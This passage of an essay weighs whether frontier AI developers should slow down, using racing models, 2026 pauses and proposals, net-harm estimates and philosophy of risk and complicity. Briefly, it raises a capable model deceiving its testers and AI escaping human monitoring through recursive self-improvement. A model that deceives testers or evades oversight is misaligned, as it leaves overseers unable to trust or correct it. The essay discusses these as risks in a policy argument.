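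In the middle region, a firm that expects its rival to pace does better by pacing too, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other whatever the other does. "If we stop, others will continue" may then be true only because everybody believes it, and a credible announcement could be enough to change what everyone does. The low-hazard region isn't a prisoner's dilemma either, because both firms prefer racing there. Their interests conflict with those of the public, whose losses the model leaves out.

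Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain. But two evenly matched firms will pause to let safety catch up only if it isn't too far behind. If the gap is too large, closing it would take so long, with the danger continuing throughout, that the firms would rather keep racing. So if AI is already far ahead of our ability to control it, the model gives little reason to expect them to pause.

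It also assumes that both firms agree on the danger, but the people running AI companies may not. If one chief executive thinks the chance of disaster is 1% and another thinks it is 50%, the first may see no reason to slow down, whatever the second does. So evidence about risk could matter as much as promises, because a developer that convinces its rivals of the danger gives them a selfish reason to be careful.

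### Why does secrecy make restraint harder?

Developers use their newest models internally before releasing them, sometimes for months, so a rival can be well ahead without anyone outside knowing. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed delay between building a capability and deploying it, and the other firm sees the capability only when it is deployed. A firm that has promised to slow down can therefore go at full speed throughout the delay. By the time its rival finds out and starts racing, the firm has a lead that the rival can never close.

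With the same numbers as before and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing together is worth 0.40. By the paper's formula, cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival notices immediately, so neither firm would cheat. If the rival never notices, cheating is worth 0.417, so secrecy creates a real prisoner's dilemma in which both firms are tempted. In this middle region, the firms keep pacing only if cheating is detected quickly enough. Above the upper cutoff, they keep pacing however long detection takes, because the danger alone deters racing.

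Fudenberg and Koh see this as an argument for embedded evaluators, outside inspectors who work inside a developer and follow its unreleased models. Evaluators would shorten the time before a rival learns of any cheating, but only if they have enough access to detect it and somebody passes on what they find. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to give evaluators the kind of access employees have. According to Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the companies have let evaluators in but without the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

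### What happened when developers slowed down in 2026?

A small test of this began on September 12, 2026, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises its three steps: companies should accept embedded evaluators, democratic governments and the industry should regulate the pace of AI together, and the United States should coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, soon expressed support. More than 1,300 employees of frontier developers had already signed a similar open letter.

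Later that month, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models to work on safety and security. It has since said the pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

Amodei published a second part to his essay on November 30, revealing that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Anthropic mainly wanted to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) from theft and to improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after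 training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research aimed at making later models more capable.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It may be substantial for Anthropic's business, but it would reduce the risk only slightly in Gan's model. If the delay had the same effect as six weeks' slower progress by one of three developers, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 74%.

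Outsiders also have to take the delay largely on trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on October 26, before it sold shares to the public. Tech Trenches, though scornful of the essay, accepts that something in the schedule probably did move, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Diario TI reports that Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work and plans to move more than 100 others, which is expensive and harder to fake than a date.

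OpenAI said on November 30, two months after its own pause, that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. That suggests it hadn't seen a rival clearly match the pause. Google seems to have kept releasing models quickly. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Freedom Bunker's hostile account of Amodei's essay, counts four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and November 18. Anthropic and OpenAI also kept releasing leading models, as Actualno notes in *Страх от загуба на контрол*, and said they meant to moderate the pace, not stop. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9.

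None of this settles the matter, because developers finish training models well before releasing them. Google could have cut back sharply in September and still launched four models that autumn. To find out whether it did, we would need to know when it started its training runs and how much compute it used, which developers don't disclose. Anthropic's delay came after OpenAI's pause, which is consistent with Anthropic slowing down because OpenAI had, but equally consistent with both companies being frightened by the same summer of break-ins.

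In the clearest case of imitation, OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators soon after Anthropic made it. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the tactic but objects that Anthropic also draws rivals into the race for more powerful AI, and that it could set an example from second place. Giving an evaluator a desk is also a much smaller sacrifice than losing months of progress, so rivals' willingness to do the first is weak evidence that they would do the second.

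### Two proposals on the same day

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published a statement in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people. The limits could rise as safeguards and human abilities improve. They wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). Before crossing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what a model does.

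OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other tests. It has promised to publish its own perplexity figures even though rivals could learn from them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such disclosure should make pacing easier if other developers can trust the numbers. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* gives reasons for doubt. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The figures also come from OpenAI's internal code, which outsiders can't check. OpenAI's statement leaves out where the first limit should be, who would enforce it, and what would happen to a company that ignored it.

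Amodei wants a law instead, because he thinks one company that doesn't comply could endanger everyone. He mainly wants to restrict recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without human involvement. For an initial 60 to 90 days, no developer could use a much more capable new model to advance the next generation, except for safety work. Regulators could also block the training or release of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This is much closer to Gan's common rule than anything the companies have agreed to so far, although Amodei proposes no figures for the thresholds and leaves that choice to a qualified agency.

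### What does the White House Accord require?

The companies had already signed one joint commitment. On September 29, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Gan describes it, each company agrees to four layers of protection:

- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including in cybersecurity and biosecurity
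- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which reviews the findings

The signatories will also meet regularly to agree on safety standards. The Accord is voluntary, has no penalties, and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. It doesn't require the companies to publish their audit results. DeepSeek and the other Chinese developers have not signed it.

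In Gan's model, the Accord can make AI safer but can't slow the race, because each developer gains as much from speed as it did before. As with compulsory safety spending, developers would cancel part of the benefit of better safety research by going faster. If that research became 25% more productive, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 66%, whereas it would fall to 63% if developers kept to their old pace. Turning the Accord into law would make the audits compulsory but would leave each company free to choose its speed.

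This may be slightly too pessimistic. The developers in Gan's model never observe one another, so the model can't capture any benefit from audits that reveal what a rival is doing. If the auditors shared their findings with the other signatories, that might reduce the secrecy that makes pacing so fragile. The Accord includes no such provision, but the companies could use their regular meetings to start.

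### Would pacing protect the leading companies?

Sacks's charge of regulatory capture came up again after Amodei's second essay. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected within hours that the leading companies would write the rules and shut out newcomers, Freedom Bunker reports. He also complained that Amodei worries at length about controlling AI but never about controlling the officials who would have the power to switch it off.

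Amodei's law would apply only to frontier developers, so a start-up selling video tools wouldn't have to comply. This answers part of the objection, but it wouldn't help a newcomer about to reach the frontier. Whether pacing favours the leaders also depends on its design. If a rule slows every developer equally, whoever is ahead stays ahead. A capability threshold stops the leader first and gives the others time to catch up. A leader that wanted to protect its position should prefer an equal slowdown, but Amodei has proposed something closer to a capability threshold.

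Developers that agree with each other to slow down also face a legal problem, because competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less. Gan cites a warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring that even the Accord's regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns. US officials judge qualifying research ventures and standard-setting case by case, weighing their effects on competition, and Gan argues for treating an agreement on the pace of research differently from one on prices or output. Less research would also free up computing power to serve customers. But the model contains no prices, so we can't use it to work out whether customers would benefit overall, and Gan doesn't claim that an exemption from antitrust law would be harmless. A law that sets the pace would avoid much of the problem, since the companies wouldn't need to agree on anything.

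### Would pacing hand the lead to China?

Amodei calls a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first if American companies stopped. He defends a slowdown on the ground that the United States is far enough ahead to slow down. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If Chinese developers carried on at full speed, a six-week delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead, and several such delays in a row would use up all of it.

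However, a follower may not be able to keep up its speed once the leader slows down. Copying a proven method is easier than finding a new one, and some of China's progress may depend on American discoveries. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, particularly when measured by how far Chinese developers would advance the frontier on their own. Amodei also wants to protect the lead by tightening chip export controls and limiting Chinese companies' remote use of data centres.

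If China is the only obstacle to a halt, a halt that included China should be acceptable. Mowshowitz asks Amodei whether he would support one, and suspects he wouldn't, because Amodei also believes AI can be built safely and would bring enormous benefits. Those may be good reasons, but they don't depend on whether others will continue.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, the two governments wouldn't necessarily race. If both believed the danger was high, each would have its own reason to slow down, and if they believed it was low, they would race. If they believed it was moderate, each would need to know that the other was slowing down too, and inspectors would find it much harder to get into a rival state's laboratories than into OpenAI's offices.

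The early signs for a joint slowdown were poor. Alberto reports that Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. Amodei's export controls make that charge easier to believe. They could give American developers time to be careful, but they also give Beijing a reason to treat any offer of a joint slowdown as a trick.

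## When is a developer net harmful, and when is it acting wrongly?

A developer that could lower the risk of catastrophe by slowing down may still make the world safer than it would be without that developer. To judge whether the developer is net harmful, we have to compare the probability of catastrophe with and without it, then account for its other effects, such as how soon new medicines arrive. Whether it wrongs the people it endangers is a separate question.

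### A calculation with invented numbers

A developer changes the probability of catastrophe in five main ways. It brings powerful AI forward, which leaves less time to prepare, and it puts pressure on rivals to hurry. It also does safety research, influences standards and laws, and may take the lead in place of a less careful company. The record suggests the direction of each effect but not its size, so the numbers in this example are invented.

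Suppose that without the developer, the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone would be 20%. (Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, gave the same figure in 2023 as his subjective estimate of the chance that AI turns out catastrophic, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.) With the developer, powerful AI arrives six months sooner. Each lost year of preparation adds 2 percentage points to the probability, so this adds 1 point. The developer also has a 20% chance of building powerful AI first, and if it does, the probability of catastrophe is 15% instead of 20%, which subtracts 1 point on average.

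| Effect of the developer | Change in probability of catastrophe (invented) |
|---|---|
| Powerful AI arrives six months sooner | +1.0 points |
| Rivals hurry and take less care | +1.5 points |
| Extra safety research | −0.8 points |
| Better standards and laws | −0.5 points |
| It may lead in place of a less careful rival | −1.0 points |
| Total | +0.2 points |

The probability rises to 20.2%. In a world of 8.3 billion people, the extra 0.2 points amount to 16.6 million expected deaths.

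Faster AI development also brings benefits sooner. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes (Bostrom, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, 2026), or 31 million in six months. If AI-designed medicine would prevent a tenth of those deaths, and the world gets the medicine only if there is no catastrophe, the developer saves about 2.5 million expected lives but is still net harmful by about 14 million expected lives.

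The developer breaks even if its chance of getting there first is about 23% instead of 20%. At 25%, it becomes net beneficial and saves about 6.6 million expected lives, although its conduct hasn't changed. The original developer, with a 20% chance, would also be net beneficial if the new medicine prevented all of the deaths instead of a tenth of them, saving about 25 million lives.

The verdict changes so easily because the total is a small difference between larger numbers. If each of the five effects could be 50% larger or smaller, the total could range from 2.6 points of added risk to 2.2 points of reduced risk. Anyone who is sure that a particular developer is or isn't net harmful must be confident about several of these effects at once.

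Adding up expected deaths is also open to question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this method favours a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die over a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies, because the first has half the expected deaths. But many people think large disasters deserve extra caution. They might reject even a slightly higher chance of extinction in return for earlier cures.

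### Which numbers could anyone measure?

With access to company records, researchers could measure some of the factors behind the table. They could check whether rivals shortened their safety tests after a developer released a strong model, whether those rivals adopted the developer's published safety methods, and how far lawmakers copied its policies. Training schedules might show how much the developer sped up its rivals.

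None of this would show how much the probability of catastrophe changed. That depends on how much an extra year of preparation helps and how much more dangerous a rival would be in the lead. Both are matters of judgement, as is the original 20%.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who studied AI risk at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made this kind of judgement shortly before he joined Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he says he feels worse about the AI landscape when he imagines it without the company, and concludes that Anthropic is net positive in expectation. He is less sure of this than he would like to be, and notes that the comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing, which for many of them might be safety work elsewhere. He also acknowledges a conflict of interest, since he was about to receive shares in the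 company.

Carlsmith is wary of counting on Anthropic to do good things that would badly hurt its business. This matters most for the last effect in the table, since a leader has to give up some of its lead to be careful.

It is even uncertain whether some safety work lowers or raises risk. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* argues that without regulation, careful developers adopt new safety methods and slow down while reckless ones ignore the methods and pull ahead, so the leader is likely to be more reckless than if nobody had done the research. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* argues that selfish developers will accept larger gambles than would be good for humanity. A safety method that makes a launch somewhat less dangerous could then lead them to launch when they would otherwise have waited. These arguments seem plausible for safety work that slows a developer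 down, but much weaker for methods that also improve a product, because rivals have their own reasons to adopt those.

### One developer, the whole industry and the next data centre

Suppose there are five developers like the one in the table, and each raises the probability of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points. Each adds so little only because the other four would carry on without it. If all five closed and nobody replaced them, the probability might fall from 20.2% to 1%, a drop of 19.2 points, which is much more than the one point their individual effects add up to.

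A founder deciding whether to start a company that can't influence what the others do should use the 0.2-point figure, while the 19.2 points are relevant to a government considering a rule for all five. Dividing the 19.2 points equally gives almost 4 points per developer. That might be a fair way to split a bill for safety research, but it isn't an estimate of what would happen if one developer closed.

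The benefits are also much larger for the industry as a whole, because without it nobody gets the new medicine at all. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery on a patient who would otherwise die. In his simplest model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. Superintelligence could develop treatments that keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would extend this to about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it immediately raises life expectancy when

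(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If the treatments added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% applies to a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Developers in a race are mostly choosing between launching sooner and launching later, and anyone who survives a delay can still gain the 1,400 years. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.75% of everyone alive. So even if superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived, waiting a year would save more of today's people than would die during the wait, provided it cut the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points.

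Bostrom's fuller models allow safety to improve over time. In these models, it is best to launch quickly when the initial risk is low, and usually best to wait a few years when it is higher. He often favours moving fast to reach the necessary capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment. But he counts only people who are already alive and leaves future generations for later work. Including them would favour waiting longer, since extinction would prevent all of them from living, while a ten-year delay would deprive hardly any of them of the new medicine.

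A developer's next expansion should be assessed separately from its record so far. Suppose a company has lowered the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point, mostly through safety methods it has already published. It now wants to build a data centre that would add 0.5 points by speeding up the race and remove 0.3 points through further research. Building it would raise the risk by 0.2 points overall, so the world would be better off if the company didn't, even though it would still be better off with the company than without it. Conversely, a company whose founding made the world more dangerous may now do more good than harm by staying open, because closing wouldn't undo its past effect on the race.

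### What is wrong with imposing the risk?

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, imagines a family in a taxi that has to stop because a bridge is opening for a ship. The driver asks whether they would like him to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. Häggström compares the driver with Altman, who was about to release GPT-5. Both the possible benefits and the possible loss are far greater with a new AI model, and nobody knows the odds. The driver also asks his passengers first, whereas Häggström writes that Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people he may be endangering.

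No catastrophe followed OpenAI's release of GPT-5, but that doesn't make the objection wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing under a heavy load. If someone sends the load across and the bridge holds, most of us would still think the decision was wrong. Häggström's example is the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Physicists thought it very unlikely that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but their report called for further work on the question, and the test went ahead anyway.

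Häggström accepts that no one can live without putting other people at some risk. He wouldn't object to the taxi driver's manoeuvre if its chance of causing a fatal accident were 10⁻³⁰, much smaller than the risk of crossing a street. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept from AI. He has put his own at 2%, partly because he hopes AI could save humanity from other dangers. Häggström doesn't give a figure, but thinks the present risk is far above any he would accept. He also warns against applying the limit separately to each new model. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, a catastrophe would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

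### Don't we all impose risks on one another?

Driving to work exposes strangers to a small risk of death without their consent. If everyone had an absolute right not to face any risk from others, driving and most other activities would be forbidden. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two ways to avoid this result. The first treats a risk as a violation of someone's rights only above a certain threshold. The second allows some infringements of rights but requires compensation for all of them. The paper finds serious practical problems with both, and concludes that the right is untenable without a good account of where the threshold lies.

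Some risks are clearly impermissible, even if we can't say exactly where the line is. We can't say exactly how fast is too fast on a residential street, but 200 kilometres an hour is too fast. Amodei estimates a 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong, which is far higher than the risk people impose by driving carefully. A developer who believes the risk is one in a billion can much more plausibly call it an ordinary risk of life, but would need good evidence for that belief.

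*Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* (2024) suggests that some of the puzzles come from thinking about risk only in terms of probability, when it can also depend on what is normal. When a careful driver kills someone, something abnormal has usually happened, such as a brake failure. On this view, a lot depends on whether an AI catastrophe would be a freak accident or the natural result of building systems that nobody can reliably control. Most people who expect catastrophe think it would be the natural result.

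Risks on the road are also easier to accept because drivers impose them on each other roughly equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a view that imposing a risk on someone is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of exchanging risks and benefits that works to that person's advantage. Frontier AI fits this badly, because a farmer in Malawi who never uses a chatbot may die in the same catastrophe as OpenAI's shareholders, but has no comparable power to endanger them and would receive a much smaller share of the profits.

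Compensation can make an unequal arrangement fairer. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path. He is one of ten million people in this position, each with a one-in-a-million chance of serious injury from falling aeroplane parts over a lifetime. Jeb loses an arm. Contractualism is the theory that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle allowing it, with each person's complaint considered separately. Its defenders disagree about whether to assess Jeb's complaint before or after the injury. Beforehand, he faces only a tiny risk, and travellers' loss if nobody could fly easily outweighs it. Afterwards, he has lost an arm, which is worse than any traveller's inconvenience. Endörfer argues that people in Jeb's position are owed compensation for the injury they actually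 suffer, not just for the small chance of suffering it.

Human extinction would be different because everyone would die. Each person therefore has a serious complaint even beforehand, perhaps about a 10% chance of death instead of one in a million. Compensation, like liability, could help only with smaller disasters that developers could afford to pay for.

### Would the benefits make up for it?

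Bostrom's surgery analogy is persuasive largely because the people at risk could also gain a great deal. But a surgeon normally needs the patient's permission, even for an operation that is clearly in the patient's interest. Humanity also isn't a single patient, so a developer that goes ahead is choosing for people who may disagree about the risk. A dying woman of 80 might accept a 20% risk of extinction for a chance of a cure, while her healthy granddaughter would rather wait ten years.

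In *Full speed ahead!*, his reply to Bostrom, Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. He also suspects that most people would be appalled at accepting even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a very long life. That is a guess, though he cites polls in which Western publics favoured slowing down. Most of the benefits of powerful AI would still be available after a delay, so they are a better argument for building it eventually than for racing to build it.

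Häggström wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent. He doesn't require everyone to agree, because one person could then block any large project. In his earlier paper he also calls for democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. A public statement on superintelligence similarly calls for a ban on building it until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and strong public support for doing so. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have signed the statement. Carlsmith hadn't signed it when he published his essay, because he wanted to work out what kind of public support a safe technology should need beyond ordinary democratic decisions.

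A global referendum would be much better than leaving the decision to a few chief executives, though none has ever been held, and a majority's consent doesn't obviously entitle anyone to risk the lives of the minority.

A reader of *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* objects that the same kind of argument would have condemned industrialisation, which also transformed people's lives without asking them. The reader sets aside worries about whether AI will do what its makers intend. That is a large exception, because nobody who built a cotton mill thought there was a 10% chance that it would kill everyone. The comparison works better against people who object to AI only because it will change society.

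### Does "others would do worse" justify racing?

Carlsmith thinks that AI has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's entire future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He also thinks the medical and economic benefits don't currently justify developing superintelligence. In his view, the only viable justification is that somebody else might develop it anyway. This is a lesser-evil defence, in which a developer admits to doing something that would normally be wrong but says the alternative is worse.

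Suppose a drunk man is about to drive a lorry full of explosives through a town. A sober woman can't stop the lorry, but she can take the wheel. Nobody in the town has agreed to the risk, but she is justified in driving because she makes the town safer. If she is as drunk as he is, she can only say that the town is no worse off. If he was sober but she had good reason to think he was drunk, she has an excuse. She shouldn't have taken the wheel, but we wouldn't blame her much.

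Now suppose she leaves him at the wheel and sets off in a second lorry full of explosives, hoping to arrive first. She may still be justified, for instance if the drunk man will turn back once she has arrived. But she has put another dangerous lorry on the road, so it isn't enough to show that she drives better than he does. Most new developers are in her position, because they rarely replace a rival and may make their rivals move faster.

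The defence also depends on there being no safer option. A developer whose existence makes the risk lower than it would be if it closed down might lower it further by building slightly weaker models or publishing more of its safety research. The defence would then justify its existence but not everything it does. The defence is weaker for anyone who helped create the emergency, as Anthropic's founders arguably did by training GPT-3.

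*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) criticises lesser-evil reasoning in a case where companies mistreat Emma, an emulated human mind, for the greater good. It points out that people have often used such reasoning to excuse atrocities, so we should start out sceptical. It also argues that appealing to a race is self-fulfilling, since the reason for mistreating emulated minds would disappear if every company refused to do it. The paper doesn't treat this argument as decisive, because the ethics of technological races are difficult. Emma's case also differs from a developer's, because the companies deliberately harm her, while AI developers are trying to avoid a catastrophe.

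Still, reasons to race can be self-fulfilling too, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model when the danger is moderate. Carlsmith considers the related idea that a developer should follow whatever policy it would want every developer to follow, which would mean not racing. He answers that some developers seem determined to race whatever anyone else does, so one company's restraint won't lead them to hold back. That is a reasonable answer for those developers, but a company can't assume that all its rivals are like that, particularly when several of them say they would accept a common limit.

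Häggström lists four likely reasons why developers continue despite knowing the danger: they think someone else will do it otherwise, they believe it matters for humanity that their own company gets there first, they are confident they can handle the problems, and they have commercial incentives. He stresses that an explanation isn't automatically an excuse. A company that races because stopping would lose it money, and adds that others would race anyway, is behaving like someone who always takes advantage of other people's cooperation. To use the lesser-evil defence, the company must have good grounds for thinking that it lowers the risk, and the calculation above shows how hard those are to get.

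### What would a developer owe the people it endangers?

If the woman in the lorry is justified only because she can't stop the other driver, she should warn the town, help anyone who is trying to stop both lorries, and pull over if she finds she is making things worse. A developer that relies on the same defence has similar duties.

A developer should disclose what it knows about the danger, including evidence that weakens its case for continuing. People can't agree to a risk or vote against it if they don't know about it, and outsiders can't check a developer's claim to be the lesser evil without information about its models and incidents. Häggström thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model. He doubts that current tests can do this, because no set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, a capable model might deceive its testers,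 and the testers have to use the model before anyone knows whether it is safe. If he is right, honest disclosure would include admitting that current tests can't show that a model is safe.

The developer should also support binding rules that would remove the need for a lesser evil. Carlsmith sees a clear solution in principle, which is to make sure nobody develops superintelligence until people understand much better how to do it safely, and he thinks Anthropic should be ready to take part. A developer can oppose a badly written law and keep its defence, but if it resists a workable limit that would also bind its rivals, it can no longer say they leave it no choice.

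Finally, a developer should be ready to stop. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, even alone, and turn to advocacy or to safety research that it gives away. He wishes he were more confident that Anthropic would do this. In an interview quoted by a reader of Carlsmith's essay, Karnofsky, speaking only for himself, said he would want to stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If it was unclear what the AI wanted, he would first ask whether a pause would persuade governments and other companies to act or just attract ridicule. He didn't think he could name in advance a test result that would settle the matter.

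That may be sensible, since a pause that nobody follows could waste the company's influence. But it leaves the decision to people who would lose money and standing by stopping, and the public can't tell whether the time to stop has already passed. A developer could keep some flexibility and still publish a list of the kinds of evidence that would make it stop, then let embedded evaluators say publicly when that evidence appears.

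## When does helping a harmful enterprise make the helper responsible?

No developer can train a frontier model without other people's money, chips and work. If the developer wrongs the people it endangers, those who help it may share responsibility for that wrong. Philosophers call this complicity, which means knowingly contributing to, or taking part in, a wrong that someone else commits. If the developer has a good lesser-evil defence, its helpers have no wrong to share in, so any blame they deserve depends on the case against the developer.

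Complicity is also different from being net harmful. *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, a review of a book by the philosopher Gregory Mellema, discusses a dealer who sells a rifle to an assassin when other dealers would have sold him a similar one. The sale may leave the world no worse off, since the victim would have died anyway, but few people would call the dealer innocent. The main theories of complicity disagree about whether what matters is that he supplied the rifle or that the killing would have happened without him.

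### Is taking part enough?

*Christopher Kutz on Complicity* sets out two assumptions most of us make: a person is accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it, and only if they could have controlled whether it happened. Kutz, a legal philosopher at Berkeley, thinks both assumptions fail when many people cause a harm together.

Kutz's main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945, when hundreds of planes started a firestorm that killed tens of thousands of people. With so many planes, the city would have burned even if any one crew had stayed home. Each airman can truthfully say that he made no difference. If that clears him, it clears every other airman too, and Kutz points out that nobody is then accountable for what they all did.

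In *Complicitous Accountability*, a chapter of his book *Complicity*, Kutz (2000) argues that accountability depends on a participatory intention, an intention to do one's part in something that a group does together. An airman who meant to do his part in bombing Dresden is accountable for the bombing, whatever his own bombs hit. His intention makes him accountable in some form, but the right response to him also depends on his position and on who is responding. A woman who lost her family in the bombing may have reason to treat him differently than a historian would.

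Collins and de Haan's *Interconnected Blameworthiness* makes a related distinction between how much of a group's harm a member has to answer for and how blameworthy she is. Shared intentions, members' influence over one another and common knowledge all increase how much she has to answer for. How blameworthy she is depends mostly on what she controls, though luck also plays a part.

Kutz's theory applies better to an engineer who helps train a model than to a customer who pays to use it. The engineer intends to do her part in building the model, while a customer who wants help with his tax return doesn't intend to help build anything. If building the model is wrong, the engineer takes part in that wrong, even if a colleague could have written the same code.

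But even the engineer doesn't intend a catastrophe, whereas the airmen did intend to bomb a city. Whether she takes part in a wrong depends on how we describe the project. She could be both "building a better model", which sounds innocent, and "building a model that might kill everyone", which doesn't. The theory applies most clearly if the second description is accurate and she knows it.

Kutz's firebombing example may also be the wrong kind of case for judging outsiders. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, distinguish many ways of being involved in other people's wrongdoing. They argue that the pilots' actions together made up the firebombing, which makes each pilot one of the wrongdoers rather than someone who merely helped them. The review of Mellema's book similarly criticizes Kutz for mixing the puzzles of complicity with those of group action too early. A chip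 supplier or a customer is usually outside the group, so we also need a theory of helping.

### Does the help have to make a difference?

Unlike Kutz, John Gardner, who taught jurisprudence at Oxford, holds that complicity requires causation. *Complicity and Causality* (2007) argues that wrongdoers and accomplices both affect what happens, but accomplices do so through someone else's wrongdoing. If a woman pays a hitman to shoot her rival, he is the killer, and she is an accomplice because she caused him to do it. Gardner treats help that has no effect on the wrongdoer as a failed attempt to help, which may still be wrong but isn't complicity.

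Gardner argues that being easy to replace is not in itself an excuse. He rejects the reasoning of the arms dealer who says that if he didn't sell the weapons, somebody else would. The dealer has to answer for his own sales, and he can't offset them with the sales his competitors would have made. He could use those other sales as a justification only if he had traded in order to prevent them, and arms dealers generally trade to make money.

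Two people might each invest $10,000 in an Anthropic funding round. One hopes to help a careful developer stay ahead of reckless ones. The other expects the shares to go up and, when a friend objects, says that a worse company would otherwise lead. Under Gardner's argument, only the first investor can use that defence. This seems right as a judgement of the investors' characters, but less helpful as advice. If the money really does make a catastrophe less likely, we shouldn't tell the second investor to withdraw it just because his reasons were selfish.

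Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, replies that people can be complicit in a wrong without having any effect on it. In a case he adapts from a New Zealand trial, a man named Larkin overhears a plan to rob a liquor shop and stands guard outside without telling the burglars. When the police arrive, one of the burglars shouts a warning just before Larkin can. Kutz still considers Larkin an accomplice because his help could have mattered, even though it turned out to be unnecessary and the burglars didn't know about it.

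Kutz applies the same reasoning to the US government lawyers who wrote memoranda defending the abuse of prisoners after September 11, 2001. Officials might well have gone ahead without the memoranda. He argues that the lawyers are responsible anyway because they intended their advice to help and it could have made a difference. In his view, causation matters in deciding which kinds of act are dangerous enough to condemn, but we don't have to prove that each act had an effect.

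He also criticises the idea that an accomplice makes a difference by turning a crime committed without his help into one committed with it. If someone lends a murderer a red shirt to wear instead of a green one, the murder is slightly different, but the shirt plays no part in the killing. Gardner can answer that lending the shirt doesn't assist the murderer, but he then needs a way to tell what does count as assistance, and he can't do that by asking whether the murder would have happened anyway.

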